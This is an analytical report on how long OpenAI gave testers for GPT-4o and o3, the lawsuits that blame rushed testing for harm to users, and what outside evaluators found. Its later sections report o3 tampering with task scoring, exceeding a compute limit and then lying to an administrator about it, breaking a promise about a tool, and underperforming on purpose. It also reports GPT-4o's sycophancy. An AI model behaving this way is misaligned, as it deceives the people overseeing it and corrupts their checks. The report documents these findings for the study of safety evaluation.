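He also questioned limiting the framework to harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. People who have been persuaded of something may not want to change their minds back, even though the effects of persuasion may look reversible. In his view, OpenAI should measure such a risk long before it becomes dangerous.

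OpenAI's argument is stronger for models like GPT-4o, which did not outperform professional writers overall, than for a much more capable model. It would be easier to accept if the company had at least kept persuasion as a research category, as it did with some other risks. thezvi made the same point.

The change also made emotional influence on users, the kind at issue in the lawsuits, less likely to fall under the rules that can stop a launch.

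### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports their allegations that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent and encouraged him to end his life. They blame OpenAI's design choices, its lack of warnings and its inadequate safety practices, including the rushed launch. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted their allegation that the earlier deadline "made proper safety testing impossible".

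Other plaintiffs followed with similar claims about the testing:

| Suit | Filed | Allegation about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 2025 | Altman brought the launch forward and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming |
| Seven further suits | November 2025 | OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into one week |
| State of Florida | June 2026 | OpenAI spent one week on a model that required months of testing |
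| Carrier | June 2026 | OpenAI dropped a plan to launch later in the year, after rigorous testing |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | OpenAI moved from release to release with insufficient testing |

Two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed the seven lawsuits of November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, is suing over harm to himself rather than the death of a relative. In Tech Justice Law's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), he alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions and a mental health crisis, and he blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing".

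The eight states make a broader claim. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting its products as safe, especially to parents. They also complain in general terms that OpenAI tested successive releases insufficiently, but this does not add much to the case about GPT-4o's test week.

The number of suits is also a poor measure of the amount of evidence, because several have the same lawyers and use nearly the same words. The passage on testing in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, closely matches the one in the Carrier complaint, and both repeat the party anecdote from the Washington Post. Florida's claim that Altman overruled safety staff had appeared in the Raine complaint about nine months earlier, so it may not be an independent discovery either.

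In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter died by suicide in July 2025, quotes a tester who called the shorter testing time "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Her lawyers present this as a comment on GPT-4o, but their footnote cites the Financial Times article of April 2025, which was about the models OpenAI was then preparing, including o3. The quote is therefore not evidence about GPT-4o's testing.

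The plaintiffs may have better evidence than what the press has reported. Tech Justice Law said in a press release that the Raines expected to submit proof that OpenAI's own safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o. Internal messages showing this would strengthen the claim that OpenAI ignored a warning, but it would matter what the team objected to. A complaint about too little time to test for biological weapons risks, for example, would not show that staff had foreseen harm to vulnerable users.

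### OpenAI's answers and the state of the cases

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint on 25 November 2025. The company called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to the filing as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors that existed before he first used it.

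Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reported that OpenAI's answer in court was a general denial, with defences that included lack of causation, misuse of the product and Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quoted the misuse defence, in which OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to the teenager's "unauthorized" and "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT.

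A general denial formally disputes every allegation, including the claim about rushed testing, but OpenAI does not seem to have given a specific public answer to that claim in these cases. A lawyer for the family, quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, complained that the company had ignored "how GPT-4o was rushed to market without full testing". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to present the facts with care and said the original complaint had used selected parts of the chats that needed more context, but it did not discuss the testing. Its lawyers may see no reason to argue about the test week if they can defeat the claim on causation.

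By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, in which one judge can manage similar cases together. Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that Tech Justice Law expected its four newest suits to join that proceeding. Florida and the eight other states are suing in their own courts. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately, and the plaintiffs' accounts of the harm remain allegations.

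### Would more weeks of testing have prevented the harm?

The argument that the short test led to the harm holds only if five things are true: OpenAI cut tests it would otherwise have run, those tests could have found the fault, the fault already existed in May 2024, OpenAI would have been willing to act on the finding, and the fault contributed to the harm. The courts will have to decide the last of these from evidence about each person.

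There is good evidence that OpenAI squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests into about a week, but less that it had planned months of testing. Carrier's complaint states that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for later in 2024, but gives no source.

The claim that a longer test would have caught the alleged fault is weaker. The tests that OpenAI shortened covered only the framework's four catastrophic risks. The persuasion studies came closest to the alleged fault, but they measured political opinions after an article, a clip or a conversation, not whether a lonely person came to depend on the model or how it responded to someone in distress over several months. Three more weeks for the same tests would have given the preparedness team more reliable scores for the same four categories.

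OpenAI did look for some of the relevant problems in its separate red teaming. The outside testers covered self-harm and "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks", and from the second phase they held multi-turn conversations with the model. OpenAI reported in the system card that some early testers used language that might show they were bonding with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It called these cases apparently benign but said they needed study over longer periods. It also warned that a model able to remember details about a user could create "over-reliance and dependence".

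OpenAI had therefore noticed and described a version of the problem within three months of the launch. But it associated the problem mainly with the new voice features, while Carrier's complaint concerns typed conversations. For text and images, OpenAI wrote that it had found no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models.

The fault also probably did not fully exist at launch. GPT-4o changed repeatedly after May 2024, and Carrier says that ChatGPT responded appropriately to her daughter's distress throughout 2024, including the months after GPT-4o became the default model. She describes a reply in January 2025 as fairly neutral and says it appropriately encouraged human contact. She blames updates from November 2024 onwards for making the model more personal, agreeable and likely to keep a user talking. If she is right about the dates, a longer test of the May 2024 version could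 have missed the fault because much of it was not there yet.

The best-known of these updates, in April 2025, made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In a statement quoted by IBTimes UK, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI introduced this fault almost a year after the test week, so testing before the original launch could not have found it.

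The April update cannot explain every case, though. The Raines' son died on 11 April 2025, before OpenAI released the update, so any fault in the model he used must have come from the launch version or from changes made in the eleven months after launch. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit about medical advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave in early 2026, shortly before OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app. The May 2024 tests are a weak explanation for what the model did that much later.

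OpenAI's beta framework had no category for emotional dependence, so even if testers had found signs of it in May 2024, the rule against release would not have applied. Someone would still have had to persuade the company's leaders to delay the launch.

### The plaintiffs' best reply

The families can reply that a company with more time might have chosen different tests, and that they are not asking for more weeks of the same ones.

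The Raines base this argument on a comparison with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, they allege in their complaint that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on long conversations, but tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question and then moving on. By that method, GPT-4o scored 100% on a category covering instructions for self-harm. Hendrix quotes their claim that OpenAI had tested the model "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts".

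That claim goes slightly too far, because red teamers did hold longer conversations with GPT-4o. But a red teamer's session is very different from months of daily use, and the perfect score came from the method least likely to reveal the problem. *News Alert* (2025), the Raines' side's summary of the amended complaint, adds that OpenAI acknowledged after the Raines sued that its safeguards can "degrade" over many exchanges. This supports them on the most important technical point, that a model can pass every test made up of single questions and still fail in a long conversation.

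In their amended complaint of October 2025, the Raines also allege that OpenAI changed its written rules for the model's behaviour on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. The earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. The new ones required it not to end or change the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. If OpenAI made this change to GPT-4o itself that week, testers had only a few days to see how the two instructions worked together.

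However, 8 May is the date on the published document, and the model's training may have changed earlier or later. There is also a reasonable case for staying in the conversation, since a flat refusal could leave a person in distress without help. The rule's possible benefits and serious risks are a good reason to test it thoroughly. The Raines also allege that OpenAI weakened the wording again in February 2025, which a longer test before the launch would not have covered.

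This reply is persuasive about what OpenAI should have tested, but less persuasive about the effect of having only a week. A basic test of long conversations does not take months, because a computer can play the user and produce hundreds of exchanges in a day. If OpenAI left such a test out, it was more likely because it was not looking for this kind of fault than because it lacked time. The company also had eleven months between the launch and the death of the Raines' son to run one, and the launch date cannot explain why it did not. Launching first did, however, mean that the public used the model while the question remained open.

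The families could also win without proving anything about the test week. Carrier's claims include strict product liability, which depends mainly on whether the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings, regardless of how carefully the maker tested it. A rushed test would matter more to her negligence claims and her request for punitive damages, which concern OpenAI's conduct. A verdict against the company would therefore not necessarily mean that a longer test in May 2024 would have found the fault.

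## How long did the testers of o3 have?

OpenAI faced new criticism of its testing almost a year after GPT-4o's launch. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers far less time than it once had. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, along with a smaller reasoning model called o4-mini.

### What the Financial Times reported

Besides a narrower claim about o3, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models, while earlier testers had several months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary that Investing.com published the same day, attributed the report about the latest models to eight people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also reported that the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks.

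Eight sources are a better basis than the three people who spoke to the Washington Post about GPT-4o, but it is unclear how many of the eight had tested a model themselves. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) described all of them as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. "Familiar with the matter" is looser and could include people who heard about the testing from colleagues. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* mentions a former technical employee among the critics in the story, who might know less about OpenAI's newest models after leaving the company.

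OpenAI reportedly wanted to release o3 as early as the following week, which would leave some testers less than a week for their safety checks. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person who was testing o3 at the time: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The tester thought that OpenAI wanted the model out faster because demand for it had grown, and called this "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

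These remarks show that someone close to the work thought the schedule was dangerous. They don't include a number of days. The person may have been an employee or an outside tester, and the two groups can receive a model at different times.

Other outlets soon merged the two claims. The Decoder wrote that testers had just days to evaluate o3, though the Financial Times had reported the shortest window for only some of them. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that the company used to allow months and now gave days, which sounds like a rule for every tester and every model.

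At least one earlier release supports the general claim, since METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Complaints continued after o3. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release.

The figure of less than a week for o3 was partly a forecast, because OpenAI had not announced a release date when the story appeared. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, so a tester with less than a week must have received the model on 10 April or later, at most a day before the story. Anyone already testing o3 when the story came out had at least five days until the release. The tester the newspaper quoted may therefore have had slightly more than a week, or may have expected an even earlier launch.

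The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the hurry. The Decoder lists Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals they meant, while TechBriefly and Windows Central focus more on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have identified a single event that set o3's release date, as Google's conference allegedly did for GPT-4o.

### Did GPT-4's testers really have six months?

The Financial Times compared the new models with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It reported that testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4. One person familiar with the testing said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The same person said of OpenAI's leaders, "They are just not prioritising public safety at all."

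A commenter on *o3 oh my*, a blog post about o3's announcement, recalled that GPT-4's pretraining ended in August 2022, about seven months before release. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If the commenter's memory is right, a version of GPT-4 existed early enough for six months of testing.

But the commenter raised the gap to question how OpenAI had used it. After pretraining, developers still have to train a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, and the commenter knew of no reason to think that safety testing, rather than this further training, took up the seven months. The comment is one person's recollection on a forum, and it doesn't show that safety testing was brief. Still, it is reasonable not to assume that the whole time between training and release is spent on testing.

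Testing and further training can also happen at the same time. If they did for GPT-4, its testers may have had six months with a model that kept changing, and much less time with the version that OpenAI released. The closest equivalent for o3 would then be the whole period in which outsiders could test any version of it, which lasted nearly four months, from its announcement to its release.

The comparison also sets the longest window for GPT-4 against the shortest for o3. GPT-4's testers had "up to six months", so some probably had less, and only some of o3's testers had "less than a week". A fairer comparison would use the typical window for each model, or the time the same organisation had with both, but the Financial Times' figures do not allow either.

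GPT-4o, which came between the two models, makes the change look less sudden. Its final tests took only one week in May 2024, about eleven months before the story about o3 appeared.

The remark about two months is more useful than the six-month total because it concerns what testers found. It comes from one anonymous person, but if it is accurate, a similar two-week test of GPT-4 would have missed dangerous capabilities. Other models may not need two months. GPT-4's testers may have needed that long to bring the capabilities out, but they may also have started on that area late or received a more capable version partway through. GPT-4 came out before the Preparedness Framework existed, so its testers presumably had to invent many tests that o3's testers could run ready-made.

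### From the December preview to the April release

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. It invited safety researchers to test the model from that day but did not release it to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's next-generation o3 model will arrive early next year*. Simon Willison also recorded the offer of "public safety testing" in his live blog of the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that day, "We are starting safety testing and red teaming now," as quoted in *o3 oh my*.

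The release came 117 days after the announcement. An outside researcher who got access immediately and kept it would have had almost 17 weeks with some version of o3. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI gave all of o3's testers just days. The 17 weeks is only an upper limit, though, because an offer of access on 20 December does not show when researchers received the model, how many did, or how long they kept it.

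The original schedule would have left testers less time. Altman said in December that o3-mini, a smaller version, would launch around the end of January, then six weeks away, and that o3 would follow "shortly after that". OpenAI released o3 about eleven weeks after the end of January, but there is no sign that it delayed the model to give testers more time.

The December preview may also have differed from the model that the public received. Both were tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles on a low-compute setting and 87.5% with more computing power. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reported in *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* that the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. On the high setting, the model often failed to return an answer.

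Those scores don't prove that OpenAI released a different model, because the settings may not be equivalent. A model that uses much more computing power on each puzzle can do better without any change to its training. But a researcher who tested the preview in January could not safely assume that the results applied in April. The released o3 could also browse the web, run code and analyse files, and it is unclear whether researchers could use the preview with all of these tools.

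Some outsiders had o3 before launch for purposes other than safety. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that early testers praised the model's analytical rigour and that external experts found fewer major errors in its work than in o1's. Their time with o3 should not count towards the testing window, because people who try a model on business or programming problems may notice something alarming but are not looking for it.

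### METR's 15 days

OpenAI gave the clearest figure for the length of an outside safety evaluation. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, published on the day of the release, OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days". OpenAI gave METR some of its own test results to help METR interpret its findings. METR found that o3 sometimes cheated on the tasks, but did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk.

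METR's 15 days of access were to "earlier checkpoints" of the models. OpenAI wrote that it gave its third-party assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, the versions it intended to release, but it did not say when it provided either. METR may therefore have had the launch candidate of o3 for much less than 15 days, and its main results come from earlier versions.

The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* described METR's work as a three-week evaluation. Three working weeks contain 15 working days, so the two figures may have the same origin. But "spanned" sounds more like calendar days, and METR could have had access for three weeks and worked on the models during 15 days of that time.

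On either figure, METR had at least twice as long as the week it had with GPT-4.5 two months earlier. It still wrote in its report on o3 that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time. The news site TechCrunch covered that remark and later clarified that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1.

Given the clarification, METR was complaining only that the time was short for the work. That is a serious complaint from an organisation that specialises in such tests, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had cut METR's time since o1. A claim that testing windows were shrinking needs other evidence, such as the accounts of the Financial Times' eight sources.

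Several other organisations had early access:

| Evaluator | What it tested | Length of the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Ability to act without human help | 15 days |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and strategic deception | Not stated |
| Pattern Labs, a security company | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Not stated |
| US AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological capabilities | Not stated |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, and an early version of the safeguards | Not stated |

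The list shows that o3 went through a fairly wide range of outside tests. OpenAI gave a length only for METR's work, so the other four could have had a month or a few days. Any of them could have supplied one of the newspaper's anonymous sources. OpenAI separately gave external red teamers several checkpoints of o3, some nearly final, to look for unsafe answers to questions about images. It didn't say how long that work lasted.

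OpenAI's own staff ran the tests that the Preparedness Framework requires. The length of that work is unknown too, and nobody from OpenAI seems to have given a figure for o3 comparable to GPT-4o's one week. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. It used version 2 of the framework, which was published the day before the release, so the group had presumably seen the new thresholds before publication.

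### How "days" and "15 days" can both be true

OpenAI's figure of 15 days is compatible with the Financial Times story, because the two accounts' figures cover different people and different parts of the work. The 15 days can look like a correction because the story was published before the system card came out.

| Figure | Whose time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 117 days | Safety researchers who took up the December offer | The longest possible access, starting with the preview |
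| Three weeks | METR, according to The Decoder | The evaluation before release |
| 15 days | METR, according to OpenAI | Work on earlier checkpoints |
| Less than a week | Some testers of o3, according to the Financial Times | Safety checks before the expected release |
| "Just days" | Staff and outside groups, according to the Financial Times | Evaluations of OpenAI's latest models in general |

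The simplest explanation is that different testers started at different times. METR could have begun in late March or at the start of April, and another group in the week before the launch. Some tests, such as those of safeguards, need a nearly finished model, so they have to start later.

A single tester could also give several honest answers. Suppose that an evaluator received an early checkpoint on Wednesday 26 March, worked on it every weekday until Tuesday 15 April, and got the launch candidate on Friday 11 April. These dates are invented, but they fit the calendar of o3's release. The evaluator could say that it had access for three weeks, that it worked for 15 days, or that it had the launch candidate for five days before the release, three of them working days.

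Which of these numbers matters most depends on how much the model changed between the checkpoint and the launch candidate. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, testing a checkpoint should be almost as useful as testing the final model. If an important ability or safeguard was added after the checkpoint, the five days would be a better measure of how well the evaluator had tested the released model.

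Even the generous figures of two or three weeks are much shorter than several months, which supports part of the newspaper's story, and METR itself considered its time short. The system card shows that not every tester had "just days" with o3. It cannot refute the claim that some had less than a week, because OpenAI gave no dates for the launch candidates or for most of the evaluators.

### OpenAI's reply

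Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the schedule, telling the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move" and how thorough it was. TechBriefly also carried the quote. Heidecke had an interest in defending the process because he was responsible for much of it. He spoke under his own name, while the people who described the shortened testing were anonymous.

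OpenAI added that it had made testing more efficient by automating some of it. According to Windows Central, the company said this had allowed it to shorten testing, and that it had tested its models and reduced their risks to avoid catastrophic harm. If that account is accurate, OpenAI and its critics agreed that testing had become shorter but disagreed about whether it had become worse.

Automation justifies some reduction in testing time. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a team that has already tested o1 and o3-mini does not have to write all its questions again. If OpenAI ran the same tests on o3 as on earlier models, with as many attempts and equally careful checks of the results, it lost little by shortening the testing period. But the eight sources said the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how many hours its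 staff spent on each model, or which tests it had added and dropped.

The argument is weaker for outside evaluators. OpenAI's automated tests don't shorten the work of setting up METR's tasks or reading the records of what o3 did in them. METR counted a task as failed if o3 had cheated to complete it, so someone had to find the cheating before the scores were reliable. Faster testing inside OpenAI may also leave outside evaluators with less time if the company is ready to launch sooner.

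Heidecke's answer also differs from what OpenAI told Fortune about GPT-4o, that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Balancing speed and thoroughness means giving some weight to speed itself. Most companies would accept that, and testing a model forever would protect nobody because its safeguards also need to reach users. But under OpenAI's rules, the company's leaders decide how much thoroughness to give up for an earlier launch.

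## What can a test of a few days miss?

A few days is enough for some safety tests, but others take far longer. Computers can do some of the work in parallel, so a company with more computers finishes that part sooner. The rest depends on people or on steps that must happen in order, and extra computers barely speed it up.

### Tests that more computers speed up

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs of a task, and the runs are independent. If testers do 24 runs, the chance that the model behaves well in all of them is 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 0.79, so the testers have only a 21% chance of seeing the fault. They need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

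| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 24 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 99.5% | 14 |
| 10% of runs | 92% | 29 |
| 1% of runs | 21% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 2% | 2,995 |

If each run takes an hour, 299 runs take twelve and a half days one after another, or an hour all at the same time. A company with enough machines therefore loses little by having days instead of months for a test like this.

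By the same arithmetic, if a fault doesn't appear in 24 runs, testers can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 12% of runs. After 299 clean runs that limit falls to 1%, which is still high for a product that people use millions of times a day.

The calculation also holds only if testers chose the right task and would recognise the fault. If a model misbehaves only in situations that the test set leaves out, repeating the set will never reveal it. If the grading catches only 80% of cases, testers need 373 runs instead of 299. In the o3 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its confidence intervals covered the randomness between attempts at the same problem but not all of the variation between problems, so they could be too narrow for a very small test set. Using more computers to run more attempts reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

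### Work that takes calendar time

Elicitation is slow because each attempt depends on the last. Testers try a prompt or a tool, read what the model did, work out why it failed and change something.

OpenAI's hacking tests show how much the result can depend on the help a model gets. OpenAI asked o3 to break into a simulation of a small online shop's network and find sensitive information. o3 failed both unaided and with a rough plan, but succeeded fairly reliably when it received part of the code for a solution. That code gave away some of the answer, so the result doesn't fairly measure what o3 could do alone, but it suggests that o3 could manage much of the attack and got stuck at particular points, where better tools might have helped. Testing that would have taken more rounds of trial and error.

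To run a trial with human experts, a company has to recruit them and wait for them to finish. OpenAI compared o3's answers about faulty laboratory procedures with those of 19 scientists who had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. A company can save time by reusing the experts' answers as a baseline for later models, but this comparison measures how well a model answers questions, not how much it helps a novice. The four biological tests that OpenAI listed for o3 were all sets of questions. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A trial with novices would have been the most direct way to check this, but probably also the hardest to fit into a few weeks.

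A test of a few days will miss an effect that takes two months to develop, and nobody can speed up the effect. In the system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) warned that repeated use of a model over "weeks or months" might affect people in ways its evaluations had not captured.

Evaluating a fine-tuned model takes slow preparation as well as computing. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes training copies of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, staff had to collect tasks related to creating a threat and build an environment where the model could practise them while browsing the web. Computers could speed up the training, but people had to design the tasks and judge whether the training had worked.

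METR (2025) reviewed the method and suggested improvements. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. Improving one fine-tuned evaluation could therefore take almost three calendar weeks, longer than the test week for GPT-4o.

Reading transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task, is also slow. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes how the organisation looked for cheating by o3. METR picked out suspiciously high scores on some tasks and had another AI model flag suspicious runs on others. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff read the flagged runs. They also read every run in three groups of tasks and found far more cheating than the high scores alone had revealed, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low.

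METR also compared the two methods on runs by an older model from another company, Anthropic. Both methods caught two cases of cheating, the AI monitor alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. This overlap suggests that both missed about one further case, although five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. METR concluded that it might have significantly undercounted the cheating.

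Some cases also required judgement. On one programming task, models often tried to read answers that weren't there. METR counted this as cheating, but a reasonable tester could have decided otherwise.

Finally, a test is useful only if there is time to act on the results. When testers find a fault, developers have to work out the cause, retrain the model or add a safeguard, and test again for both the original fault and anything the repair has broken. If a fault is found two days before launch, developers can cancel the launch or switch to an older version, as the fallback plan for GPT-4o allowed, but they have little time to repair the model. A staged release can provide some of that time. For example, OpenAI did more human probing and automated testing before it widened access to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

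### What the outside testers of o3 found

METR, which had 15 days, found the clearest fault, reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. According to OpenAI's summary, METR detected it in about 1% of o3's attempts. On one task, making a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

o3 probably cheated on this task in between about 9% and 40% of runs, far above the 1% average. At a 1% rate, METR would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of seeing five or more cases in 24 runs. At the rate METR observed, 13 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. METR found the fault quickly because it had a task on which o3 cheated often. It could try only a limited number of tasks in 15 days, and o3 may have had other faults on tasks that nobody gave it.

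METR's own figures vary even more. METR reported that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thought the difference might be because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, because the tasks were harder, or because the software around the model was different. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time, so in that case it had not simply misunderstood the task.

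METR also measured o3's ability, and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. These tasks were longer than METR had projected from earlier models.

The true figure could be higher still, because METR could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model hides how much it can do. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but the outputs would not necessarily have revealed it. According to OpenAI's summary, reliable detection would probably require testers to analyse a model's internal reasoning, and outsiders who test only a fully trained model can give limited assurances. Another month with the same access would not have removed this doubt, because METR needed to see different things, such as o3's reasoning and versions from earlier in training.

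Apollo Research gave o3 a goal, pushed it strongly to follow that goal, and watched for deception. o3 scored lower than o1 on these tests but still deceived people in some of them. In one, o3 had a limit of 100 computing credits and instructions not to change it. o3 raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through scheming but could cause smaller harms if nobody monitored it.

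Apollo also saw o3 deliberately underperform on some evaluations when this helped it towards its goal. Apollo had set up the goal, so this does not show that o3 held back in METR's tests, but it makes METR's doubt harder to dismiss as theoretical.

In Pattern Labs' hacking tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Its average success rate was 51% at avoiding detection, 29% at simulated network attacks, and 29% at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, partly because it sometimes mistook a small setback for total failure and abandoned a good plan.

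The score of zero on hard challenges is the most reassuring of these results, but it comes from only four challenges. A model that could solve a third of all challenges at that level would still fail all four of a randomly chosen set about 20% of the time. Repeating the same four would do little to reduce this uncertainty. Pattern Labs would have needed more hard challenges, which experts have to write.

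### Should a company test a checkpoint?

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to evaluate one model and release a different one, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released.

According to the system card for o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of the model, a near-final checkpoint and the version it launched. It described the difference between them as small improvements from further training on the same base model. Outside red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used the earlier version, and all other evaluations used the launched one. OpenAI determined that the results from the earlier version remained valid.

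OpenAI used the older version for the tests that needed people. A computer can repeat a question set on the final version within hours, but a company can't bring back hundreds of participants whenever it adjusts the model. Using the older version also gave people more time. OpenAI opened it to a public contest in breaking the model's safeguards on 4 January, 27 days before the launch. To run every test on the final version, OpenAI would have had to shorten the human tests or launch later.

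OpenAI handled o3 similarly, running automated evaluations on intermediate versions and then a final automated sweep on the launch candidates. There is some evidence for OpenAI's side on cheating, the most important fault METR found. METR wrote that its cheating figures came from an earlier version of o3, but that it had seen similar results on the released one.

OpenAI also used a near-final checkpoint for the fine-tuned evaluation of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes the checkpoint as similar in capabilities to the release version, but warns that the numbers for the two are not exactly comparable.

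Testing a checkpoint gives a reasonable estimate of what the released model can do if later training is minor, but it is less reliable for predicting how that model will behave. A little more training can change how readily a model refuses requests or flatters users while leaving its knowledge of biology much the same. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, made the model more sycophantic.

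The claim that the two versions are "nearly identical" is also OpenAI's own judgement. The company could support it with little effort by running the same automated tests on both versions and publishing the differences each time. If a difference were large, outsiders would know that the human tests need repeating.

### Did OpenAI skip fine-tuned evaluations?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific charge. He is well placed to make it, since he and a colleague led the company's work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, according to his interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*.

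In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler called OpenAI's promise in the beta framework to test fine-tuned models "truly laudable" and noted that no other AI company had made it. But after reviewing the public reports, he could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping the promise. He argued that companies underestimate what their models could do if they never train a copy for a dangerous task and test it.

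One reader of the post said his team had started work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022. He recalled thinking then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them, and his colleagues had agreed that it eventually would. Another reader pointed out that nobody can test the most capable version of a model before release, because users later build better tools around it. The reply was that companies sometimes already have their own specialised versions and do not seem to test even those.

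The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models, so it was unclear how o1 or o3-mini would have done after the same training. Adler gave engineering a more transmissible virus as an example of what such a test might cover.

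OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. This does not address Adler's charge, which was that there was little evidence OpenAI had kept its own promise, not that it had broken an industry standard.

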